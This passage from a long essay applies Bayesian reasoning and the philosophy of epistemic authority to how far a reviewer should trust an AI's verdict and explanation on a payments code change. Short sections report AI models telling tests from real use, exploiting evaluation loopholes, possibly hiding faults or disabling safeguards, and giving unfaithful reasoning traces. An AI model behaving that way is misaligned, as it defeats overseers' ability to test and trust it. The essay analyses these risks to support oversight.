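If the AI still recognises 90% of safe changes, the likelihood ratio is 2.4, and her credence after a "safe" verdict is 78%. She chose 10 by judging how much payments changes resemble the rest. If she thought the resemblance was slight, she would use a smaller number, and the six real cases would count for more. On their own, people seem to learn too slowly from new cases. Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues adjusted in the right direction within each task, but only about half as far as they should have under the model.

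### Records made under testing

Three hundred clean test results put a bound on an AI's error rate in tests, but they carry over to ordinary work only if the AI behaves the same way there, and more test cases don't help if it doesn't. Assuming that it does is safe for most software but less safe for current AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

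How much this matters probably depends on what the record is meant to show. An AI that overlooks a dropped connection because the code is complicated will likely overlook it in a test too. A clean test record is weaker evidence that an AI would never hide a fault or switch off a safeguard, since a model that would do so in ordinary work might not when the situation looked like a test. To judge that risk, the firm should give more weight to cases chosen at random from ordinary work and checked afterwards. These cases take longer to collect, and the firm will discover some failures only after they have done harm.

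### Judgement calls without an agreed answer

Some questions have no outcome to check the AI's answer against. Overseers can find out whether the payments change charges someone twice, but whether the new code is elegant enough, or worth the effort at all, is partly a matter of opinion. On questions like these, the AI's record can only show how often it agreed with certain people.

The benchmark by Baig and colleagues shows how uncertain such an answer key can be. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by a model. When they worked alone, their preferences matched each other's only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each of which a confident researcher had scored at least two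 points apart on a five-point scale.

Fable 5's score of 60% therefore applies to the clearer cases and provides little evidence about close calls. It also measures how well the model predicts researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which produced better research. If a model disagreed with the researchers because it noticed something they missed, the benchmark would count that as an error.

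Often, only part of a question can be checked against outcomes. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. A hospital can check these predictions against what happened to untreated babies. But when the algorithm reports a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are putting safety first. Doctors can use the algorithm's good record at predicting sepsis to judge how seriously to take the risk, but not to decide whether they should be more willing to accept the harm from untreated sepsis or from side effects.

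## How much weight the AI's answer deserves

Suppose the payments reviewer finds a record that covers changes like this one, and it confirms that the AI's "safe" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3. If half of such changes are safe, the verdict alone would make her 75% confident that this one is safe. Her own inspection had brought her to 60%, and combining the two gives 82%. If the inspection had left her at 40%, the combined figure would be 67%.

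If the AI is clearly better placed to know, preemptionists think she should stop at 75% in both cases, because its judgement should replace her own reasons. On the total evidence view, she should weigh its judgement together with her own reasons. Most of the debate concerns human experts, such as doctors and physicists, and philosophers have only recently extended it to AI.

### The argument from track records

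Preemption goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who applied it to political authority. Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in 2012. Jäger explains in *Epistemic Authority* (2022) that, on this view, a person who learns what an authority thinks should adopt the authority's belief or credence and replace her own reasons on the matter with the single reason that the authority holds it. The AI's answer is just "safe," with no credence, so the nearest equivalent for the reviewer is the 75% that follows from the AI's record and the base rate.

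The main argument for preemption is about accuracy, and a count of cases makes it easier to follow. Suppose the reviewer inspects 1,000 changes, half of them safe. Each one either looks good to her, which puts her at 60%, or looks doubtful, which puts her at 40%. Of the safe changes, 60% look good, compared with 40% of the unsafe ones. If her errors are independent of the AI's, the changes divide like this:

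| AI's verdict | Her impression | Safe changes | Unsafe changes | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Good | 270 | 60 | 82% |
| Safe | Doubtful | 180 | 90 | 67% |
| Unsafe | Good | 30 | 140 | 18% |
| Unsafe | Doubtful | 20 | 210 | 9% |

If the reviewer had to answer yes or no alone, she would be right about 600 of the 1,000 changes, while the AI is right about 800. They disagree about 440, and the AI is right about 320 of these. Raz considered someone who leans towards the authority but sometimes overrules it. If the reviewer overruled the AI in half of the disagreements, with no way of picking the right half, she would lose 160 correct answers and gain 60. Her accuracy would then be 70%, and she would match the AI's 80% only by following it every time.

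In this example, the argument works for yes-or-no answers. The AI is right about most of the changes in every row, so her impression never gives her a reason to reject its answer. But she also needs a credence, and she can use her impression to make hers more accurate than the AI's. Under preemption, she would be 75% confident in the safety of each of the 600 changes that the AI calls safe. That is right on average, but too low for the 330 that look good to her and too high for the 270 that look doubtful.

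The difference matters when a decision is close. Suppose holding up a safe change does one unit of harm and merging an unsafe one does four, so she should merge a change only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. If she put every change at 75%, she would hold up all 600. Since 450 of them are safe, this would do 450 units of harm. If she used her own impression too, she would merge the 330 changes she put at 82% and hold up the rest. Merging 60 unsafe changes would do 240 units of harm and holding up 180 safe ones would do 180, for a total of 420. The reduction is small because her impression is weak evidence, but the track-record argument is no reason to forgo it.

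### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives an argument that applies directly to credences. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday assumption that two events either are simultaneous or are not. Her own experience supports the assumption, and if she gives that experience any independent weight, her credence will differ slightly from Einstein's. But Einstein has almost certainly considered such experiences, and he is better at physics than she is, so the difference is most likely a mistake on her part.

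Grundmann compares this to learning that a red lamp is shining on some objects that look red. Their appearance stops being evidence that they are red, and looking again, however carefully, does not help. In the same way, Einstein's judgement removes the weight of Sara's experience rather than just outweighing it.

The argument holds only if Sara has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacks, that his judgement rests on matters outside physics, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. For the payments reviewer, the condition about unshared evidence matters most, and whether she meets it depends on how she arrived at her 60%.

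Suppose her own estimate came entirely from the test results. The tests pass for 96% of safe changes and 64% of unsafe ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises her estimate from 50% to 60%. The AI also reads the test results and never calls a change safe when a test has failed. Of the changes it calls safe, 75% are safe. All of them have passed the tests, so knowing about the pass adds nothing to the verdict. If she multiplies the likelihood ratios anyway, she counts the tests twice and arrives at 82% instead of the correct 75%, which preemption would have given her.

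Now suppose her 60% came from information the AI didn't have, such as a conversation with the payment provider's engineers about dropped connections. If this evidence is independent of the AI's errors, 82% is correct, and she would ignore her own evidence if she stopped at 75%.

Real cases often lie between these two. She and the AI have usually read the same code, which makes it shared evidence in Grundmann's sense. But two readers of the same code can make different slips, and a second careful reading may catch what the first one missed. What she needs to know is whether her impression still separates safe changes from unsafe ones among those that the AI has called safe. The weight of a good impression is then:

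P(looks good | safe, AI says "safe") / P(looks good | unsafe, AI says "safe")

If this ratio is 1, her impression adds nothing to the AI's verdict, and she should stay at 75%. If it is 1.5, she should go to 82%. A firm that keeps reviewers' first entries could estimate the ratio from past changes that the AI called safe. It would compare the share of sound changes that had looked good to the reviewer with the share of faulty ones that had.

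The same ratio helps assess an argument by Katherine Dormandy about people who already agree with an authority. As Jäger presents it, the authority's belief plus another good reason supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone, provided that the two reasons are consistent and logically independent and that neither makes the other less probable. The passed tests meet these conditions but still add no support. Jäger also doubts that anyone can spell out the charge of double counting, since "the authority believes this partly because of the tests" is a different reason from the tests themselves. But one of two different reasons can still make the other redundant.

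### Objections to preemption and the replies

Lackey, Dormandy and Jäger defend versions of the total evidence view. One of their objections is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should make a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and set off. Bocheński eventually followed him. Nothing in the story shows that the instructor had considered the trainee's reasons, which may have been good.

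Constantin and Grundmann reply that laypeople may still use any method of their own that is as good as the expert's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, anyone with good eyesight can look up, so the question falls outside the astronomer's authority. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would lose authority over the question even when the layperson looked up and saw the comet. The disagreement is mostly about the word "authority", since both sides let the layperson look. Either way, if the payments reviewer simulates a dropped connection and watches the code charge a card twice, she can use what she saw.

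A harder case is an authority who says something absurd, such as a trusted doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey objects that patients who have set aside their own reasons have no way to recognise the advice as absurd. Zagzebski answers that they can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks this answer fails if it relies on the reasons that the doctor's judgement replaced. On his view those reasons have no weight, so they cannot count against the doctor, just as the fact that an object looks red cannot disprove that a red lamp is present. Patients would need other evidence, such as disagreement among doctors or a contradiction in what the doctor says.

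Grundmann accepts that this leaves laypeople unable to reject some claims that sound absurd, but points out that such claims can be true. For example, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it could sit about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. Most people guess that the gap would be close to zero.

A reviewer who weighs all her evidence needs no special rule for absurd AI verdicts. Suppose the AI calls a code change safe, but she finds a path that appears to charge a card twice. Such apparent faults turn up in 1% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe ones. If she starts at a 50% chance that the change is safe, and her errors are independent of the AI's, the apparent fault and the AI's verdict together bring that chance down to 9%. If she were poor at reading payments code, she would raise more false alarms, so the two rates would be closer together and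 the AI's verdict would count for more relative to her finding.

Lackey has also suggested following an authority except when one is sure that it is wrong. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrow version of preemption against this proposal, because laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and often because they know too little about the subject. This is a good warning, but it is partly an empirical claim. A reviewer who has recorded her credences can check how often the AI turned out to be wrong when she was sure it was.

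Lackey's most disturbing examples are of experts who abuse their position, such as a doctor who passes off an assault as a standard procedure. Hexsel answers that a lie doesn't show the patient what the doctor believes, so the patient hasn't learned of any expert judgement to defer to. A reviewer would face a similar problem with an AI that might deliberately hide faults. The AI's skill at finding faults would not by itself make its verdict of "safe" good evidence.

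Jäger allows that preemption may be appropriate when a person is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. The arithmetic supports this, because someone who cannot read code will form an impression with a likelihood ratio close to 1 and loses almost nothing by ignoring that impression.

### Deferring by degrees

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes a "database expert", who has more information, from an "analyst expert", who is better at judging what given information supports. An AI may have all of the payment provider's documentation available, and so have more information than the reviewer. It may also be a better analyst than she is when tracing what happens across dozens of functions. But she may know things about the firm's customers that aren't in any file.

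If the AI is only better informed, she can ask it for the relevant pages and judge them herself. If it is the better analyst, she should give it whatever she knows and ask for a new verdict. The AI may then repeat her own view, as the AI in the physicians' trial by Everett and colleagues tended to do with diagnoses that doctors had shown it. She can reduce this risk by giving the AI her facts but not her 60% estimate.

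She may also be unsure whether the AI is better placed at all. Lange cites a model by Bokros that deals with this in terms of expected accuracy, meaning how close to the truth one expects a credence to be. Someone who is certain that a source is more accurate on a question, and who has no evidence that the source lacks, should adopt its credence outright. Someone who is less than certain should take a weighted average:

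new credence = P(AI is better placed) × AI's credence + P(AI is not better placed) × own credence

Say the AI's credence is 75%, the reviewer's is 40%, and she is 80% sure that the AI is better placed to judge. Her new credence is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40%, or 68%. The surer she is that the AI is better placed, the closer she comes to preemption. But people are rarely certain of this, so their own opinion keeps at least a little weight, and the model therefore mostly supports the total evidence view.

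An average always lies between the two figures averaged. With her own credence at 60%, the averaging formula would give the reviewer 72%, whereas multiplying the odds gave 82%. Averaging makes sense when two assessments rest on the same evidence and she does not know which to trust. When the evidence is separate, she can multiply the odds, because two independent signs that a change is safe can support it more strongly than either does alone. If she averages when her evidence is independent, she will hold up changes she has good reason to merge.

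*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) considers experts who doubt themselves. A traditional principle, Reflection, requires a person who supposes that an expert holds certain opinions to adopt those opinions under that supposition. For example, the expert might be whichever of two AIs is the better judge of payments code, and AI A might be 70% sure that it is the better one. If a reviewer supposes that A is the expert, Reflection requires her to adopt all of A's opinions, including its 70% credence that A is the expert. But under that supposition, her credence that A is the expert has to be 100%. The principle therefore rules out deferring to any expert who might have such doubts.

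A popular repair is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that the repaired principle is too weak. A person could satisfy it while knowing that the expert always assigns 20% to whichever of two possibilities is true and 80% to the false one.

"Deference Done Better" proposes a test based on decisions, in which a person defers to an expert if, for any decision, they would rather use the expert's probabilities than their own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to a principle it calls Total Trust, which says that if a person learns that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least some number, their own estimate should be at least that number too. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate on every reasonable measure of accuracy. An expert can pass the test despite some self-doubt. For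 example, a person who is undecided between two possibilities should be happy to defer to a source that gives 90% to the first if it is true and 80% to the second if it is true.

Experts usually deserve deference only on certain questions, so the payments reviewer would apply the test only to decisions that depend on whether the change is safe. Suppose she is 40% confident that it is safe after inspecting it, and merging requires 70%. If the AI says "safe", its record supports 75% confidence, and an AI acting on that figure would merge. The reviewer would combine the verdict with her own evidence, reach 67%, and hold the change. She therefore should not hand this decision to the AI, even though it is right more often than she is and its verdict raised her confidence from 40% to 67%.

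### Lange's conditions for deferring to an AI

Lange applies the debate to AI systems that are reliable enough to count as authorities. Preemption looks even more attractive with these systems than with human experts, because an AI in a narrow field may be more accurate and does not get tired. But Lange argues that three standard objections to preemption also become stronger.

An authority may not have considered everything the user knows. High accuracy figures can lead people to assume that an AI has already taken their reasons into account, and so to drop those reasons more readily than they would with a human expert.

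Another objection is that preemption can trap people in communities that trust the wrong authorities. AI systems may make this worse by choosing what their users see. Lange adds that they lack the signs that help people notice when a human expert is failing, such as hesitation or visible gaps in reasoning. That is truer of a program that labels X-rays than of today's language models, which often hedge and lay out their reasoning. But a reviewer still has to find out whether a model hedges more when it is wrong.

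Finally, preemption requires people to give up their own reasons, and an AI that returns an output without an explanation gives them no new ones. A doctor who follows such an output has a diagnosis but does not know which of the patient's features support it.

The worries about trusting AI too much are largely predictions about how people behave. A preemptionist could accept them and still hold that people should follow an AI that deserves their trust. The objection about unconsidered evidence is stronger, because in the cases it describes, following the AI would be a mistake even for someone who judges its reliability accurately.

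In place of preemption, Lange proposes that users withhold or revisit their deference under any of four conditions:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable. The coding agent's record might come from page layouts, for instance.
- **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a history of missing faults in retry code.
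- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider, such as what the provider's engineers said.

In all other cases, the user defers. Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify for this deference, because they must stay accurate over time, their reliability must be checked continually, and users need some way to notice when one of the conditions applies. Medical imaging programs with a narrow purpose and rigorous clinical validation come close.

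Lange presents this as a total evidence view, in which users add the AI's output to their own reasons instead of replacing them. But the rule is hard to distinguish from preemption with exceptions. Grundmann also makes exceptions for evidence the expert lacks and judgements outside the expert's field, and he lets laypeople consider disagreement among experts. Suppose none of the four conditions applies to the payments change. If deferring means adopting the AI's figure, the reviewer ends up at 75% whether her own reading left her at 60% or 40%, as a preemptionist would recommend. If it means giving the AI's figure a lot of weight and then adding her own reading, she ends up at 82% or 67% respectively. Lange refers to both strong deference by default and partial aggregation, so the text supports either interpretation.

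It is also unclear what withholding deference would involve. Suppose a second AI with the same error rates gives the verdict "unsafe". If the reviewer ignored both verdicts, she would stay at 60%. But an "unsafe" verdict has a likelihood ratio of one seventh, so if the two AIs err independently, the two verdicts together should lower her estimate to 39%. An AI working slightly outside its proven area may also provide some evidence. The four conditions are therefore more useful as reasons to reconsider the likelihood ratio than as reasons to stop deferring altogether.

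Lange also claims that the proposal slows the loss of human skills, explains why distrust of an unproven AI can be reasonable, and gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on ethics, since somebody has to notice when a condition applies. But preemption with exceptions would also need someone to keep watch, so these advantages do not favour one view over the other.

### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

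Lange assumes that some AI systems could be authorities, citing Rico Hauswald's 2025 defense of artificial epistemic authorities. Some may already qualify if an authority is simply a source in a much better position to provide knowledge, but they may not if it must also have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Lange finds it very plausible that AI systems already play this role, and he thinks this counts against definitions that require beliefs.

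Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) disagree in *Experts or Authorities?*, arguing that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They also argue that a person who has properly mastered an AI system forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. According to *New Publication*, a summary from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich, an AI alone can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

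Others object that nobody can hold an AI to account. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that if large language models cannot take responsibility, they cannot be authorities either. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a related problem for research. Opaque AI tools now do part of the work that scientists depend on, but philosophers largely agree that scientists who rely on each other need to trust one another, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do.

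The exchange has continued in 2026. Boisseau argues against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, respond that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They conclude that something can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert", and that AI may be a new case of this. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* is sceptical of revising human concepts to fit AI at all, arguing that this does little to answer the important questions.

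The outcome of this dispute matters less to the reviewer's credence than it may seem. A smoke alarm understands nothing and takes no responsibility, yet a person who hears one should think a fire more likely. Likewise, if the AI's record shows that its answer of "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 3, the reviewer should update by that ratio, whatever kind of thing the AI is. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* similarly argues that one can rely on human experts without believing them on their authority.

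The dispute matters more for what she may say when something goes wrong. A senior colleague who assures her that a change is safe takes on part of the responsibility for it. If Mizrahi is right, the AI's assurance leaves her fully responsible. If Ferrario and colleagues are right, a firm that wants to know how far to trust its reviews should test reviewers and the AI together, because a good record for the AI alone does not show that the pair performs well.

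### When the overseer is an expert

Most arguments for preemption assume a wide gap in competence. Hexsel limits the thesis to laypeople, and Jäger notes that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The reviewer in the table was right 60% of the time, which is poor for a professional.

If the overseer is instead a payments specialist as good as the AI, she judges 90% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe ones to be safe. If she judges a change to be safe, she should be 75% confident that it is, the same as if she had only the AI's "safe" verdict. If their errors are independent, the two "safe" verdicts together give odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%. That is just enough to approve the change if merging an unsafe one does nine times as much harm as holding up a safe one. With preemption, she would stay at 75% and have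 to hold it up. If she thinks the change is unsafe and the AI's verdict is "safe", her confidence that it is safe should be 30%, far below the 75% that the AI's verdict alone would support.

Expertise does not settle the philosophical dispute, because Grundmann argues in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement* for a form of preemption even between equals. It also does not guarantee independence, since a specialist who learned from the same manuals and public code as the AI may overlook the same faults. In that case, the second favourable reading is weaker evidence than the first.

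Expertise does make it easier to use evidence that the AI lacks. A junior reviewer may have heard that the payment provider changed its time-out rules last week but not know whether the change makes the new code safer or riskier. The specialist can probably tell, and if she can't, she will know whom to ask.

As AI systems improve, a reviewer's general impression will change fewer decisions. If the AI said "safe" for 99% of safe changes and 1% of unsafe ones, its verdict alone would make the first reviewer 99% confident that a change is safe. A good impression would raise that to 99.3% and a doubtful one would lower it to 98.5%, and she would approve either way. But if she found a specific fault, one that appears thirty times as often in unsafe changes as in safe ones, her confidence would drop to 77% and she should still stop the merge.

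## What an explanation adds to the answer

The reviewer was 60% confident that the payments change was safe. The AI's "safe" verdict raised her confidence to 82%, but she needs 90% to approve the change. She now reads the AI's explanation, which gives three reasons: the change touches a single function, every test passes, and no customer can pay twice because each payment has a unique identifier.

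An explanation supports a claim only to the extent that it would have been harder to produce if the claim were false. If the AI can write three plausible reasons for any code change, sound or faulty, its three reasons for this one should not change the overseer's mind. She needs a check that explanations of safe changes pass more often than explanations of faulty ones. For example, she could read the code to see whether the identifier stays the same when the shop retries a payment.

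Suppose explanations pass her check for 80% of the safe changes that the AI calls safe, and for 40% of the unsafe changes that it calls safe. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises her odds from 4.5 to 9 and her credence to 90%, just enough to approve. In the earlier count of 1,000 changes that looked to her like this one, the AI called 540 safe changes and 120 unsafe ones "safe". Explanations pass for 432 of those safe changes and 48 of the unsafe ones, and 432 out of 480 is 90%. If the explanation fails her check, the change is among the other 108 safe and 72 unsafe ones, and her credence falls to 60%, where it stood before the verdict. If explanations pass equally often for safe and unsafe changes, her credence stays at 82% however good this explanation seems.

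Both rates cover only changes that the AI has called safe, because the reviewer has already counted that verdict. They also depend on how she checks the explanation. A faulty change is much more likely to pass if she asks whether the explanation sounds right than if she checks whether the identifier survives a retry. A study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gives a rough idea of how much the weaker check helps. High-school graduates judged AI answers to exam problems that most of them could not solve. Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 75% of the right answers and about 58% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.3. That ratio would raise the reviewer's confidence from 82% to 85%. Even this overstates what the explanation adds, because people who saw only the answers also did slightly better than chance.

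### When the verdict makes the reasons redundant

A detective dusts for fingerprints to find out whether a suspect was at the scene of a crime. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there, the fingerprints no longer matter. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, uses this case to explain screening off. One fact screens off another when the second is evidence for a claim taken alone but adds nothing once the first is known:

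P(guilty | fingerprints, at the scene) = P(guilty | at the scene)

Likewise, once she knows the AI's verdict, its reasons may add no further information. "Every test passes" adds nothing to "safe" if, as in the earlier example, the AI never calls a change safe when a test has failed. She could already see that the change touches a single function, so her original 60% probably took that into account. Only the point about identifiers could still change her estimate.

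If an expert's verdict always screened off the expert's reasons, nobody would need to read the reasons. Weatherson argues against a closely related principle about a person's own judgements, that a judgement screens off the evidence behind it. When someone concludes from some evidence that a claim is true, the fact that a rational person reached this conclusion is also some evidence for the claim, but counting both looks like double counting. The principle is one solution to this problem, and Weatherson argues that several popular views about disagreement and self-doubt depend on it.

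One of Weatherson's arguments is a regress. If a judgement replaces the evidence for it, then a second judgement based on the first should replace the first, and so on until no evidence remains. A defender could say that rational people make only judgements they would still endorse after learning that they had made them. Weatherson replies with a baseball forecaster who knows that he is slightly overconfident. On reflection, he could endorse only credences of 0, 50% and 100%, yet he should obviously be at about 80% when a strong team plays a weak one. A defender could also stop the regress after the first judgement, but Weatherson sees no reason to stop there rather than at the evidence itself. Someone who knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit should believe that it holds four pieces, even with a poor record at sums.

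Weatherson's other argument uses a medical case. Helen, a doctor twelve hours into her shift, thinks that a patient probably needs a certain drug. But the symptoms also fit conditions in which the drug would do harm, and further tests would rule these out. She knows that doctors at this stage of a shift are usually too cautious, though in fact she is not. If her judgement screened off the medical evidence, she would reason that the drug is probably right, that people in her position err towards caution, and that she should therefore prescribe it now. He thinks this would be terrible practice, because she still has evidence that the drug might be harmful.

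Applying this to an AI's verdict goes beyond Weatherson's argument, since the reviewer gets the AI's evidence second-hand and may not understand it. But Helen's case carries over fairly well. "Probably the right drug" leaves out how the treatment could go wrong, and an AI's verdict of "safe" leaves out the same kind of information. The AI's reasons might show that its verdict depends on the payment provider ignoring duplicate requests. A defender of screening could fairly reply that a more detailed verdict, listing the risks and their probabilities, would have included that information. The reasons are redundant when the verdict already contains everything in them that the reviewer could use.

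An explanation often gives a reviewer no reason to revise her belief that a change is safe. But she may find a mistake in the AI's reasons. She may also learn how thorough the AI was, since it might give the same "safe" verdict to a change it tested with a dropped connection and to one it barely examined. Or she may discover that it never considered what the provider's engineers told her, so she can combine their information with its verdict. If she can do none of this, she should keep the 82% confidence she had before reading the explanation.

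An explanation can also give the reviewer evidence that makes the AI's answer irrelevant. If the AI supplies a test that simulates a dropped connection, and the reviewer runs it and sees the card charged twice, the AI's claim that the change is safe no longer matters.

### Reasons from an advocate

A post-hoc rationale has a built-in bias, because the system has its answer before it starts writing. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a similar source, a "clever arguer" working for the owner of a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer is not allowed to lie but can leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. If the listener gives every true statement full weight, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make them believe anything.

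Yudkowsky's answer is that the listener should also consider how the arguer chose what to mention. In his example, a coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on the speaker's rule:

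| How the speaker chose what to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips in advance, to report however they landed | 89% |
| Reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head | 6% |

In the last case the other seven flips were tails. The report is the same sentence each time.

An AI that mentions three reassuring facts about a code change might have run three checks or thirty, so the reviewer can ask for a list of every check it ran, including those that failed or gave an unclear result. A log that the testing system writes automatically is better, because the AI doesn't choose what goes into it.

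An advocate's omissions are also evidence. In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky suggests that a listener's confidence should rise while the arguer keeps producing good points and drop sharply when the arguer stops, since there are evidently no more to come. A commenter called "g" adds that a run of weak points is a bad sign even before the arguer stops, because most people start with their best ones. In 1981, the economist Paul Milgrom analysed a similar situation, in which a seller can stay silent about a product but cannot lie about it. A sceptical buyer takes silence about quality as a sign that quality is poor, so sellers with anything good to report have a reason to report it.

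This reasoning only partly applies to AI explanations, because it requires the buyer to believe that the seller knows the quality and could easily disclose it. An AI may fail to mention dropped connections because it found a problem, because it never looked, or because it was told to keep descriptions short. The reviewer can narrow down the reason by asking about dropped connections directly. A vague answer is then stronger evidence of a problem than the original omission was.

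Reasons shouldn't be ignored just because someone selected them. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered, since a blue stamp is still evidence. He worries most about people who hear an argument for the first time and from only one side. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, adds that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so a convincing argument usually counts for something even if its author chose the conclusion in advance. dkl9 says that a reader who finds arguments for false claims just as convincing is "convinced by the wrong things".

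Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing two advocates. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but less well for complicated questions. A reviewer can do something similar by asking a second AI for the best case against the change, though two AIs with the same blind spot will leave out the same fault.

### Arguments one cannot assess

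Some people know that they can be convinced by bad arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. Velikovsky's case seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, and since their theories contradicted one another, most had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology believe.

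Alexander puts the argument in Bayesian terms. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing gives him no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his existing view. This is the reviewer's case of equal pass rates. Alexander thinks most people should treat most clever arguments this way, because otherwise any salesman or politician could talk them into anything. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until somebody has reviewed them systematically, because many turn out to be wrong.

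The argument is sound where its premise holds, but it doesn't justify refusing to admit even the slightest possibility that a revisionist historian was right, as he says he would. If the likelihood ratio is 1, someone who started at 5% should stay at 5% rather than fall to zero. Likewise, the reviewer may disregard an explanation she can't follow and still give the AI's verdict the weight that its record supports.

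Alexander concedes that never being persuaded by strange arguments also has a drawback, because he thinks only the people who take them seriously can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. Similarly, if an AI gives an overseer a long, obscure argument that a change is dangerous and she ignores it because she can't assess it, she may miss a real fault. She can ask a payments specialist to look without believing the argument, and the delay usually does little harm compared with the fault.

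Alexander distrusts his own reasoning only in fields that he knows little about and that are full of misleading arguments, and mostly trusts it elsewhere. A reviewer can find out where to distrust hers by copying what he did with the cranks. Her firm could mix past changes known to be faulty with sound ones and have the AI argue that each is safe. If she finds the arguments for the faulty changes as convincing as the others, her sense of being convinced has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and she needs a different check.

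### Faithful explanations and checkable ones

People often want to know why the AI answered as it did, as well as whether its reasons support the claim that the change is safe. A faithful explanation shows why, and its main use is to predict what the AI will do next. If the AI approved the payments change because of the identifiers, it should reject a similar change that lacks them. If it approved the change for being short and tidy, it will probably approve the next short and tidy change, even one without identifiers.

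The reviewer can test this by deleting the identifiers from a copy of the code and submitting it again. If the AI still answers "safe" and still mentions unique identifiers, the identifiers probably had little to do with the first verdict. She would have to repeat the test a few times because a model's answers can vary between runs.

Research gives little ground for assuming that reasoning traces are faithful. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which the trace did not always represent the process that led to the answer. Palod and colleagues cite work in which models reached correct answers through traces that meant nothing to a human reader. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the full trace. The payments reviewer may therefore be reading a model's summary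 of an already incomplete record. Traces may still often be informative, and one in which the model plans to hide a fault would be alarming however reliable traces are in general, but a trace that shows no such plan is much weaker evidence that there was none.

A faithful explanation affects the reviewer's view of the claim only indirectly, by changing how much weight she gives the AI's verdict. Suppose the AI approved the change because it assumed that the provider ignores duplicate requests, and she knows that the provider stopped doing so last month. The verdict then loses most of its usual weight, because the AI's good record comes from cases in which its assumptions were mostly true. With an unfaithful explanation, she would not have known that the AI relied on this assumption.

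A checkable explanation supports the claim regardless of who gives the explanation. Once she has confirmed that the identifier stays the same through a retry, she has a reason to think the change is safe, and that reason would be just as good if the explanation had come from a rival firm or an anonymous stranger.

Lack and colleagues go further and conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons, because the reasons look like an account of the model's process but aren't one. Like Durán and Jongsma's objection to heatmaps, their argument doesn't apply to reasons that the reader checks. In practice, many readers won't check them. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see a Google AI summary click through to a source.

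### A counterexample that anyone can check

The clearest cases of checkable support come from mathematics, and AI systems produced two famous ones in 2026. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use only polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map shows whether it is reversible near a given point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so no two inputs give the same output.

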